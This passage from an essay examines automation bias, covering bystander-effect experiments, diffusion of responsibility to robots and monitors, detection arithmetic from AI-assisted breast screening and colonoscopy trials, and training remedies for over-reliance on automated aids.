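| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure. Of those who believed four others were listening, 62% reported it within the six minutes allowed.

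The victim cares whether anybody helps, not who does. If each of n listeners has a chance P of helping, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

By the time the voice was cut off, the chance that at least one listener had helped was 85% with one listener, 86% with two (1 − 0.38²) and 84% with five (1 − 0.69⁵). The extra listeners almost exactly made up for each one's greater reluctance. But help came later when there were more listeners, and someone who is drowning may not survive the delay. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds the victim had about a 50% chance of having been helped by a single listener, and no chance with five.

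The students who did nothing had usually understood what they were hearing. Their hands often trembled, they asked whether the victim was all right, and they seemed, if anything, more upset than the students who had gone for help. Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided when the experiment ended. So these students seem to have noticed the emergency and been moved by it but still failed to act, although this was the researchers' impression and not a measurement. In a questionnaire afterwards, 26 of 65 students said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 said they had suspected a fake.

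Darley and Latané inferred how responsible the students felt from the effect of group size, rather than measuring it directly. When asked, students in the larger groups said that knowing others were listening had not affected what they did, but the results contradict this. Asking a nurse or a lifeguard whether a machine has made them feel less responsible may be equally uninformative.

### When other people make less difference

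Decades of later experiments confirmed the effect but found limits to it. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Fischer, Krueger and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these faster and are more aroused by them. In one experiment described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of people sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

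Victims of real street conflicts usually get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help the victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, fewer than four of whom intervened. Most individuals therefore did nothing, much as Darley and Latané would have predicted, but enough people were present that someone usually stepped in.

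An automated monitor has little in common with the bystanders who made help more likely. People in a street can see whether anyone else has stepped in, but a care worker usually can't tell whether a silent monitor has analysed a resident's movements correctly or missed something. The care worker's position is closer to that of the students on the intercom. Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker bystander effect when bystanders could offer physical support, which a bed sensor cannot provide. Many of the signs that people now leave to machines are also less obvious than a brutal attack.

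### Checking after a robot

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when sharing it than when doing it alone. It is common in human teams, particularly when a teammate performs well and nobody can tell who contributed what. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether it also happens with a robot. They had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. About half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had prepared these marks, which were all correct for the first 240 boards, but five defects on the last 80 boards had no mark.

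Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, compared with 4.23 for students working alone, so they missed 34% instead of 15%. The published p-value of .029 appears to be one-sided. The usual two-sided test would give about .07, so the study needs to be repeated with more people.

The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse. The researchers could therefore record which parts of each board a student uncovered without using an eye tracker, which might have made students feel watched. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the boards, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their effort and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. If so, they resembled the radiologists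 who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it. But the researchers didn't track students' eyes, so they know only what each student could have seen.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. Students with the robot went through 240 boards with every defect marked, while students working alone had to find the 72 defects on those boards themselves. By the time the robot began to miss defects, unmarked ones had become very rare, and people miss rare targets more often even when they search alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell another group that the same marks came from a simple filter, not a teammate. If that group missed just as many defects, loafing would not be needed to explain the result.

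### Does a machine count as another bystander?

If responsibility spreads to machines as it does to people, someone working beside a machine should feel less in charge of what happens. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, tested this with a game in which a balloon inflated on a screen and burst if it reached a pin. Players lost a few points for stopping the balloon and 80 to 100 if it burst. They played some rounds alone and others with a small robot called Cozmo, which could also stop the balloon. If Cozmo stopped it, the player lost no points.

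When players stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control over the result at 6.50 out of 8 if they were alone and 6.23 if the robot could have acted. The drop was small, but the player had done the same thing in both cases. In a second experiment, a faulty air pump replaced the robot and sometimes stopped inflating the balloon by itself. The ratings then hardly differed (5.82 with a working pump and 5.72 with the faulty one). In a third experiment, a human partner lowered the ratings about as much as the robot did. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that people treat a robot as an agent with intentions, and that thinking about what it might do interferes with their own decision to act.

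The burst balloons may be more relevant to emergencies than the ratings. The researchers had the robot, the pump or the human partner step in during only 60% of shared rounds, so a balloon could burst only in the other 40%. Dividing the published share of bursts by 0.4 gives the rate at which players let the balloon burst when no help was coming.

| Possible help from | Bursts when the player alone could stop the balloon | Bursts when help was possible but not coming |
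|---|---|---|
| Robot (first experiment) | 21% | about 36% |
| Faulty pump | 11% | about 14% |
| Robot (third experiment) | 9% | about 19% |
| Human partner | 8% | about 20% |

Players left the balloon too long about twice as often when they were waiting for a robot or a person, and only slightly more often with the pump. They lost about ten points on average by stopping the balloon, but would have lost about 36 (0.4 × 90) by leaving it entirely to the robot. These are omission errors of a kind, although the players had not been told how often the partner would act and could lose only points.

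An artificial partner on a screen can reduce people's sense of control. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used a similar online game in which the partner, "Bobby", was a smiling face on the screen that participants knew to be artificial. The first experiment had 123 participants and the second had 102, according to *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026). Participants felt less control when Bobby could stop the game, but when Bobby could only watch, they felt as much control as when they were alone.

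Le and colleagues also measured how long the interval between an action and its effect seemed. Some psychologists treat a shorter perceived interval as an unconscious sign of feeling responsible for the effect. By that measure, people felt more strongly that they had caused the outcome when Bobby could act. Researchers dispute what the measure means, but the result is a reason to be cautious about ratings of control. Those ratings also don't measure duty, since a nurse may feel little control over whether a patient recovers and still feel entirely responsible for trying.

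It is unclear how humanlike a machine has to be to weaken a person's sense of responsibility. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a doctoral thesis, found that people felt less control with a partner of any type, including a preprogrammed computer. This fits Le's result better than the idea that people have to see intentions in the machine. The effect seems to depend on whether the machine could step in. If so, a sensor that only alerts a nurse should weaken the nurse's sense of responsibility less than a system that calls an ambulance by itself.

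Darley and Latané also tested whether people hold back more when the other bystander is highly competent, as the makers of automated monitors say their products are. In this version, one recorded voice claimed to be a student preparing for medical school who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five students who heard it reported the seizure, after an average of 60 seconds. The result is no sign that a competent bystander discourages others from responding, but five people are too few to settle the question.

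Research on rescue robots comes closest to testing willingness to help. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why We See Rescue Robots as Helpers, Not Heroes*, participants read stories, adapted from news reports, about people or robots disinfecting hospitals during the COVID pandemic. Those who read about robots were less willing to donate or volunteer for charitable campaigns than those who read about people. In a related study, participants thought robots less courageous than people, and saw less need for human contributions after reading about robot help. Feeling that one's own help isn't needed is close to diffusion of responsibility. But the difference in willingness may have arisen because the stories about people inspired readers, not because the stories about robots discouraged them. The participants also had nobody in front of them who needed help.

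### Care homes, swimming pools and suicide-risk flags

Machines already watch for distress in several places, and they differ in who is supposed to respond.

| System | Who is meant to respond | Who might notice what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fall or patient monitor in a care home | Staff on duty | Staff on their rounds, visitors, other residents |
| Drowning detection at a pool | The lifeguard | The same lifeguard, other swimmers |
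| Suicide-risk flags from school software | A counsellor or administrator | Teachers, friends, parents |
| Suicide-risk flags on an online platform | Reviewers, who may alert emergency services | Other users |
| Suicide-risk detection in a chatbot | Often only the user, whom the chatbot refers to a crisis line | Nobody, unless the user tells someone |

The experiments with robots and virtual partners cannot show what happens in care homes, swimming pools and schools, because their participants had no resident, swimmer or pupil to look after. A system's detection rate cannot show this either without a comparison of what people notice with and without the system. Conclusions about each setting are therefore mostly inferred from how the work is arranged.

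A lifeguard with a detection system is much like a Copenhagen dispatcher with the cardiac arrest software, since the lifeguard can still see the whole pool. The danger is that the lifeguard will wait for the alarm. If it sounds only after a swimmer has lain motionless under water for 15 seconds, a lifeguard who relies on it loses those seconds, and the chance to notice an earlier struggle, even when the system works perfectly. This would also be the easiest setting in which to test this effect. Researchers could sink a manikin at unannounced times, with the system on, off or deliberately silent, and record how long the lifeguard takes to react.

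A care home worker who goes from room to room checking for falls may also find a resident who is thirsty, frightened or confused. If a fall monitor replaces these rounds, nobody will count the needs that staff then miss as the monitor's errors, because it was never meant to detect them. A fair comparison of the monitor with the rounds would have to record how often staff discover such needs without being called, as well as how quickly they reach residents who fall.

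School software diffuses responsibility more literally, because the people who know a pupil best may not be the ones who receive the flags. A teacher who notices that a pupil has become withdrawn might reasonably assume that the counsellor would already know if it were serious. But the software analyses what pupils type on school accounts or devices, so it has no access to what the teacher has seen. The teacher's observation is most valuable when the software has raised no flag, but the teacher also has the most reason to doubt it then.

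Reviewers on an online platform usually see only the posts that the software forwards to them, so careful reading can't make up for the posts it misses. With a chatbot, there may be no human observer whose attention could decline. If human attention is lost, it is because someone confides in the chatbot instead of a friend, who is no less observant or caring than before but never hears about the distress.

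### Does distress hold attention?

Most of what psychologists know about how attention fails comes from tasks with no emotional content, such as Mackworth's clock. A tired observer might still respond to a scream long after they have stopped noticing a double jump of a clock hand. Two findings suggest this. People recognise dangerous emergencies faster, and most of the students on the intercom were alarmed at once.

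But those students had little else to attend to, and the seizure was loud. At work, the signs of distress are often faint or misleading. A drowning person may go under silently, and a teenager may describe a plan to die as a joke. Distress cannot hold someone's attention until they recognise it. There is little reason to expect emotional events to be exempt from the prevalence effect when the evidence for them is weak, although a test with faint signs of suffering spread over a long watch could show otherwise.

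People who see suffering every day may react to it less strongly, but they don't necessarily help less. In the seizure experiment, the students who failed to help seemed more upset than those who helped, and a calmer person might have gone for help sooner. Each student heard only one seizure, however, so the experiment can't show how repeated exposure affects helping. When machines do the watching, staff who meet distress only through alerts would see less of it, which might keep their reactions fresh or leave them unpractised. If most of the alerts are false, staff may also learn to associate signs of distress with nothing being wrong.

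### What machines can spare people

There is a good case for delegating this kind of watching. People who read threats, abuse and suicidal messages all day see a great deal of suffering and can't act on most of what they read. In a review of complacency in healthcare, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) point out that prolonged mental overload also produces anxiety and fatigue, which can lead clinicians to avoid demanding situations. An exhausted nurse may have little sympathy left for patients. Saadeh and colleagues argue that if machines took over routine work without making clinicians complacent, clinicians could spend the saved time talking with patients. This is only a possibility, and a hospital might equally use the saved time to employ fewer nurses.

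How much distress software spares reviewers depends on how it handles the serious cases. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 messages a day, at 30 seconds each, and ten come from people in real danger. Software then forwards only 50 messages, including nine of those ten, so nobody reads the tenth. Reading time falls from over eight hours to 25 minutes, and reviewers can use the time saved to contact the nine people and stay on the phone with them. But the software has spared the reviewers more tedium than trauma, because they still read nine serious messages a day, and these now make up 18% of what they see instead of 1%.

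The software could spare people the traumatic part only by responding to the serious cases itself, and then no person would respond to them. Rotating staff, or giving each reviewer fewer hours of this work, would reduce exposure while people still responded. The hours the software saves could make either change possible.

Saadeh and colleagues also show how a machine can process its data correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about a person. An algorithm for planning hospital discharges may classify a patient who cannot walk on level ground as fit to go home with visits from a physiotherapist. That is a bad decision if the patient's bedroom is up several flights of stairs. The medical record may not mention the stairs, but a clinician who talks to the patient will probably find out about them.

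### The duty to judge

Some philosophers think deferring to a machine can be wrong even when it does no harm. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat such deference as a different fault from not checking. In their view, a care worker who never opens the door because the monitor is silent comes close to negligence. A care worker who sees a resident grimacing, judges that something is wrong, and leaves because the monitor shows nothing is deferring to it.

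People do sometimes defer in this way. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants had to decide whether to cooperate with another player. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advised to by what was supposedly an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

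Jovchevski and colleagues' moral argument starts from the view that decisions with grave consequences for someone's life or well-being should not rest entirely with a machine, because it cannot appreciate what that life is worth. Institutions therefore keep a person involved, who has a duty to justify the decision to those affected using the facts of their case, such as why this patient went home or why nobody came. Someone who deferred to the system can say only that it is usually right, which is a reason to trust it in general but leaves out the evidence they had about this patient. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that such a person has not done what they were there to do, and consider the resulting error more troubling than the same error by a machine that openly decided alone.

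The obvious objection is that people in distress mainly need someone to find them. If a monitor recognises suffering more reliably than a nurse does, a nurse who insists on independent judgement may leave more patients without help. The monitor's output is also evidence about the particular patient, like a blood test, and nobody thinks a doctor who trusts a blood test has stopped judging. Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of this. They say deference can be rational when a system is much better than people at a task and people cannot check its answer in a reasonable time.

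They would still object when the person knows something that makes the machine's general record a poor guide. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is creditworthy but accepts an AI's high-risk label, despite knowing that the AI's data included few people with irregular incomes. The discharged patient with the stairs is a similar case. The duty to judge is most convincing in such cases because the person has relevant evidence that the machine lacks. It is less convincing when both have the same evidence and the machine interprets it better.

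People sometimes defer to a machine to protect themselves from blame, even when they don't trust it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that tools for predicting reoffending were reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Darley and Latané had suggested that bystanders share blame as well as responsibility, and people can evidently shift some of that blame onto a machine. A school counsellor who ignores a suicide-risk flag may have to take the blame alone, but one who fails to act when there was no flag can blame the software. The counsellor therefore has a reason to respond to every flag, but much less reason to look for pupils the software missed.

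## Whether people and machines together detect more

A counsellor who answers every suicide-risk flag and stops looking for other pupils in danger may still reach more pupils at risk than before. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* similarly found that radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast when they used AI, 9.5% instead of 11.1%, yet they became more accurate. The chance that they would rate a random cancer as more suspicious than a random normal case rose from 93% to 97%. People can therefore detect more while searching less, provided that the machine directs them to the right places often enough.

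### Gains and losses

Let s be the machine's hit rate and c the chance that a person acts on a true alarm. Let a be the person's unaided hit rate on the events that the machine catches, and b the unaided hit rate on the events that it misses. Once the machine is in use, the hit rate on the events it misses changes from b to b*. A person working alone detects sa + (1 − s)b of all events, and a person with the machine detects sc + (1 − s)b*. The net change is

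s(c − a) + (1 − s)(b* − b)

Suppose that s = 0.85, c = 0.95, a = 0.80, b = 0.71 and b* = 0.39. The values of b and b* come from an experiment in which Taib and colleagues measured how often readers found cancers that an AI had missed. The others are invented for illustration. Among 2,000 cancers, the results would be as follows.

| | Cancers | Found by the person alone | Found with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
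| Machine catches | 1,700 | 1,360 | 1,615 |
| Machine misses | 300 | 213 | 117 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,573 | 1,732 |

Total detection rises by about 8 percentage points, although the reader's hit rate on the cancers the machine misses falls by 32 points. The gain disappears if the machine's hit rate drops to about 0.68, and it was 0.65 in Taib's test set.

The example also depends heavily on a, the share of machine-flagged cancers that the reader would find unaided. If a is 90% instead of 80%, the machine adds only 4.25 percentage points on those cancers and loses 4.8 on the others, so the reader does slightly better alone. Similarly, the machine could add little in the Copenhagen trial because dispatchers already recognised most of the flagged arrests unaided.

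The formula leaves out false alarms, so a fair comparison needs the false-alarm rate as well.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Measuring all five quantities in a real clinic is hard, but a trial can measure the total directly. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a program scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious spots.

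The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's screening finds nothing and before her next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, and the counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

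| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, although the university announced the result as fewer missed cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard.

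The higher hit rate is stronger evidence of a benefit, particularly because the false-alarm rate did not change, so screening with AI did not find more cancers just by recalling women more readily. But the hit rate also needs care, because the trial calculated it from the cancers that came to light within about two years. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with. Yet the published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers differed by only 11.

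Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later in the group without AI, in which case the two-year figures understate the benefit. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. The hit rate rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. This makes the first explanation more likely, though later screening rounds will be a better test.

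MASAI does not show how well radiologists found the cancers that the AI scored as low risk. They could have missed more of these, because a low score might have reassured the reader and there was usually no second reader. Any such loss was evidently smaller than the gains elsewhere. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The readers in this trial were moderately to highly experienced, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Less experienced readers may be more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

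### Colonoscopy in veterans' hospitals

The US Veterans Health Administration ran an even larger test. It randomly picked 42 facilities to receive devices that mark possible polyps during colonoscopy, and compared them with 97 that had to wait. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) analysed over 334,000 procedures in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

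Relative to the other facilities, that is a gain of 4.9 percentage points, or roughly 1,700 more patients with a detected adenoma among the 35,399 examined after the devices arrived. The comparison includes every adenoma that doctors found, whether or not the device had marked it, so the gain already accounts for any adenomas missed because doctors searched less carefully.

Detection rose by a similar amount at every level of skill, although Dominitz had expected the devices to help weaker doctors most, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Of the doctors who had found adenomas in fewer than 40% of patients, 55% reached 40% once they had a device. The devices account for only part of this improvement, because 20% of similar doctors without one also reached 40%.

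Most of the doctors noticed little or none of the improvement. In a survey, 40% saw no effect on their detection rate and 46% saw a slight increase, Calafiore reports. Half thought the devices raised too many false alarms, although doctors did not remove more harmless tissue than before. They may have dismissed the false marks with a glance, which is much easier in a colonoscopy than on an emergency call.

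The benefit to patients is less certain. The devices did not increase the detection of cancers or of flat sessile serrated lesions, and the researchers had no data on the size of the adenomas. At a hospital in China that did record size, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* that adenoma detection rose from 27.3% to 29.5% after the hospital introduced AI, mostly because doctors found more adenomas of 5 mm or less. The share of patients with an advanced adenoma hardly changed (5.7% before and 5.6% after). Finding more tiny growths without finding more dangerous ones improves a doctor's detection rate, but may not prevent many more cancers.

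An analysis of US health records seems to point the other way. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that the rate of interval bowel cancer was nearly half as high with AI as in earlier practice. But much else may have changed since the earlier period. Adenomas usually take years to become cancers, so finding more small ones is unlikely to have cut the rate so quickly.

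### Help for general radiologists

General radiologists read about 70% of American screening mammograms. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists who began using software from DeepHealth. The general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, about the same as the specialists' rate with the software (4.76). The specialists' own rate did not change significantly.

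The general radiologists also recalled more women, 10.4% instead of 9.06%, or about 11 more recalls for each additional cancer detected. A larger share of the recalled women had cancer than before, so the additional recalls were not random.

However, the software was only part of what changed. According to DeepHealth's own account of the study, which covered over 577,000 mammograms at 109 sites, a second expert reviewed a mammogram when the AI flagged it as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman (Axente, 2026, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*). This review raises c in the formula, because a second person checks true alarms that the first dismisses. It cannot catch a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The researchers had no data on interval cancers, so it is unknown whether the radiologists missed more of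 those. The study was not randomised, and its lead author works for DeepHealth.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane contrasts the DeepHealth study with Taib's, published a week earlier in the same journal, and concludes that the human reader accounts for their different results. But the results would be compatible even if the readers were identical, because Taib's headline figure covers only the cancers that the AI missed, while the DeepHealth study counted every cancer that screening found.

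### Why older programs disappointed

The US regulator approved the first programs for marking mammograms in 1998, and public insurance began paying extra for their use in 2002. Most American screening centres adopted them, at a cost of over $400 million a year, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

In *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied 43 facilities, seven of which used computer-aided detection. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% with the program, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Radiologists also ordered 19.7% more biopsies but found cancer no more often. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research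 Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports that a later study of more than 625,000 digital mammograms found no improvement on any measure of accuracy.

Yet in a laboratory study, radiologists had found more cancers with such a program. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screening. They identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with the program and 32.2% without it. But they also wanted to recall 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. These rates give a d′ of 0.51 with the program and 0.50 without it, which means the radiologists had become more willing to recall women but hardly better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They could have found about as many cancers without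 the program by recalling more women.

The program had marked something in 73 of the 89 normal cases, so a mark was very weak evidence of cancer. It found only 16 of the 31 cancers, though these were difficult ones that radiologists had already missed once.

Alberdi's warning against blaming every such failure on over-reliance applies here. Radiologists may have ignored correct marks because so many others were false, which would keep c close to a. Or they may have neglected the unmarked parts of the image, which would lower b*. Fenton's totals don't show which explanation is right. Newer programs make both problems less likely if they catch more cancers with fewer false marks, and MASAI's unchanged false-alarm rate is the clearest sign that something has improved. Still, the older programs spread to most of the country before anyone had good evidence from ordinary practice, and some of today's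 encouraging reader tests are much like the ones that made those programs look promising.

### When people and machines miss the same cancers

A machine adds most when it catches what people miss, so it will add less if both find the same events difficult. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) provide the figures needed to check for this overlap. They ran Mirai, a program that scores the risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 old mammograms and compared its scores with what radiologists had decided at the time. There were 864 cancers.

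| | Radiologist recalled the woman | Radiologist did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai's score above 0.20 | 575 | 66 | 641 |
| Mirai's score 0.20 or below | 141 | 82 | 223 |

Radiologists missed 10% of the cancers that Mirai scored above the threshold and 37% of those that it scored below. Of the 864 cancers, radiologists missed 148 and Mirai missed 223. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 38 of the same cancers (148 × 223 ÷ 864), but they missed 82 of the same cancers.

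In the formula, these figures give s = 0.74, a = 0.90 and b = 0.63, a much less favourable starting point than the invented example. If radiologists acted on 95% of the true alarms, they would find 34 more cancers. But if their hit rate on cancers below the threshold fell by 32 points, as in Taib's experiment, they would miss 71 more. Acting on every true alarm would gain them 66, which would still leave them slightly worse off. With a response rate of 95%, they would break even if their hit rate below the threshold fell by about 15 points.

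This calculation covers one program at one threshold, and Mirai estimates risk instead of marking tumours. A better program would have a higher s. But the calculation shows that the result depends heavily on whether the fall is as large as 32 points in ordinary screening.

Bernstein and colleagues also considered a more drastic arrangement in which no radiologist sees the low-scoring mammograms, which makes b* zero. At a threshold of 0.20, radiologists would have 75% fewer mammograms to read but would miss the 141 cancers they had caught below it. They might find more of the remaining cancers, since cancer would be less rare among the mammograms they still read. If they found 30% of the 66 they had missed there, the net loss would be 121 cancers. At a threshold of 0.05, finding the same share of missed cancers would offset the loss completely, with 36% less reading. The 30% is hypothetical,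 and the lower threshold is safe only if the real figure is close to that.

Other programs miss some of the cancers that people miss, but not all of them. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's AI detected 25% of the interval cancers in British screening records and missed the rest, as human readers had. Some of these may not have been visible yet. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study in which AI missed some cancers that radiologists had recalled but found a similar number that they had overlooked. Two readers with equal hit rates make a good pair if they miss different cancers, but comparing their hit rates alone would not show this.

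### Unfamiliar events and outages

Developers measure a machine's hit rate on the events they built it to find. For any other event, s is zero and the net change is b* − b, which is either a loss or zero. Suppose that 5% of the serious findings in a clinic are of a kind the machine was not built for, and that the invented example holds for the other 95%. If the same fall from 71% to 39% applied to the unfamiliar findings, overall detection would still rise by 6 points, so a hospital that looked only at the total would miss the loss.

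General-purpose AI models can in principle report anything, but a narrow instruction can make them leave out urgent findings. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases that each described a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung compressing the heart. The models mentioned the urgent problem almost every time when asked to report all significant findings. When they were asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule instead, two models mentioned the urgent problem in 8% or 9% of cases, and the other two in about half.

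Shin compares this to the radiologists who overlooked the gorilla, and points out that human and machine failures can compound each other. A doctor who asks only about the nodule narrows the search for both. The comparison is limited because the urgent problem was written in the text and the models had only to repeat it. Newer models may also behave differently. A simple remedy worked in a test with 24 cases, where a second AI with an open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding.

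During an outage, the machine can miss every event. If people know it is off, they can search for themselves again, and the main worry is whether they still have the skill. An editorial on the veterans' study, which Calafiore describes, warned that the devices could hide trainees' weaknesses until somebody took the devices away. That question will become more pressing because the Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities. It will also be harder to answer once every facility has them, because there will be none without them to compare.

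A silent outage is worse, because people go on treating the lack of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. If this lowered the hit rate on all events by 32 percentage points, the machine in the invented example would have to be down about a fifth of the time to cancel its average benefit. Few hospitals would tolerate that for long, although overloaded servers in Copenhagen left a quarter of calls unanalysed. But even a short outage concentrates its harm, so a clinic might miss several cancers in one week and still report good results for the year.

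### Who gains and who loses

The people the machine helps are usually not the people it harms. Bernstein's threshold of 0.20 would have avoided 5,803 unnecessary recalls but missed 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. It would have prevented far more errors than it introduced, but the women with those 141 cancers would not have benefited.

The harm may also fall on a recognisable group. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared an AI's results on scanners from three manufacturers, and a clinic usually has to use the scanner it owns. Suppose that five-sixths of the cancers in the invented example come from clinics where the AI catches 90%, and the rest from clinics where it catches 60%. It still catches 85% overall, and detection still rises by 8 points on average. But if radiologists trust the AI equally in both groups of clinics, detection rises by about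 10 points in the first and falls by about 4 in the second.

Some of the evidence on differences between patient groups is reassuring. In the veterans' study, the benefit was similar across sex, race and ethnicity, and in rural and urban areas, although most of the patients were men. Google's AI showed no systematic differences between demographic groups in the British records. When hospitals ran it on new patients, though, the mix of scores had shifted and the researchers had to reset its threshold. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, so its results cannot show whether the gains were equal across those groups.

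## What keeps human monitors attentive

People can detect more overall with a machine even when they overlook more of what it misses, but it is still worth reducing those oversights. In the invented example of 2,000 cancers, if a remedy reversed half of the drop in the reader's hit rate on cancers the machine missed, the reader would find 48 more. Whether a hospital should adopt the remedy depends on how much of readers' time it takes, how many extra false alarms it causes and how much other work it leads them to neglect.

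A remedy also has to address the cause of the error. For example, making people look for longer will not help those who already see the problem but defer to the machine.

### Letting the machine fail in training

People who have never seen a machine fail have little reason to check it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether failures during training would give people a reason to check. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, and later excluded one, to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

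In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid miss faults. The effect is very large, but the groups were so small that it amounts to about eight students against two. The students who had seen failures also called up information more often while the aid was silent, 19 times a minute instead of 14. The remedy therefore seems to work by making people check more often, which adds about a third to the work of checking.

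When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well (18% and 22% missed it). The second group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the first had learned in training. Training lets people first see the aid fail in a simulator, where it does no harm.

It is unclear how long the lesson lasts, because the students took the test the same day. An aid that misses two faults in ten is also much worse than most machines people use at work. If Parasuraman and Manzey's model is right, a long run of correct cases would gradually weaken the lesson's effect, so people would need refresher training.

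The lesson was also narrow. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis on the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students experienced wrong diagnoses in training instead. Those students checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Training should therefore include both missed events and wrong advice.

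In Skitka's flight experiment, by contrast, lessons about both kinds of error helped only against wrong instructions. A forewarned person can doubt a wrong instruction but has no cue to start checking when the machine is silent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but each of these experiments substantially reduced one kind of error.

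### Holding people accountable

Someone who expects to justify a decision has a reason to check it. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

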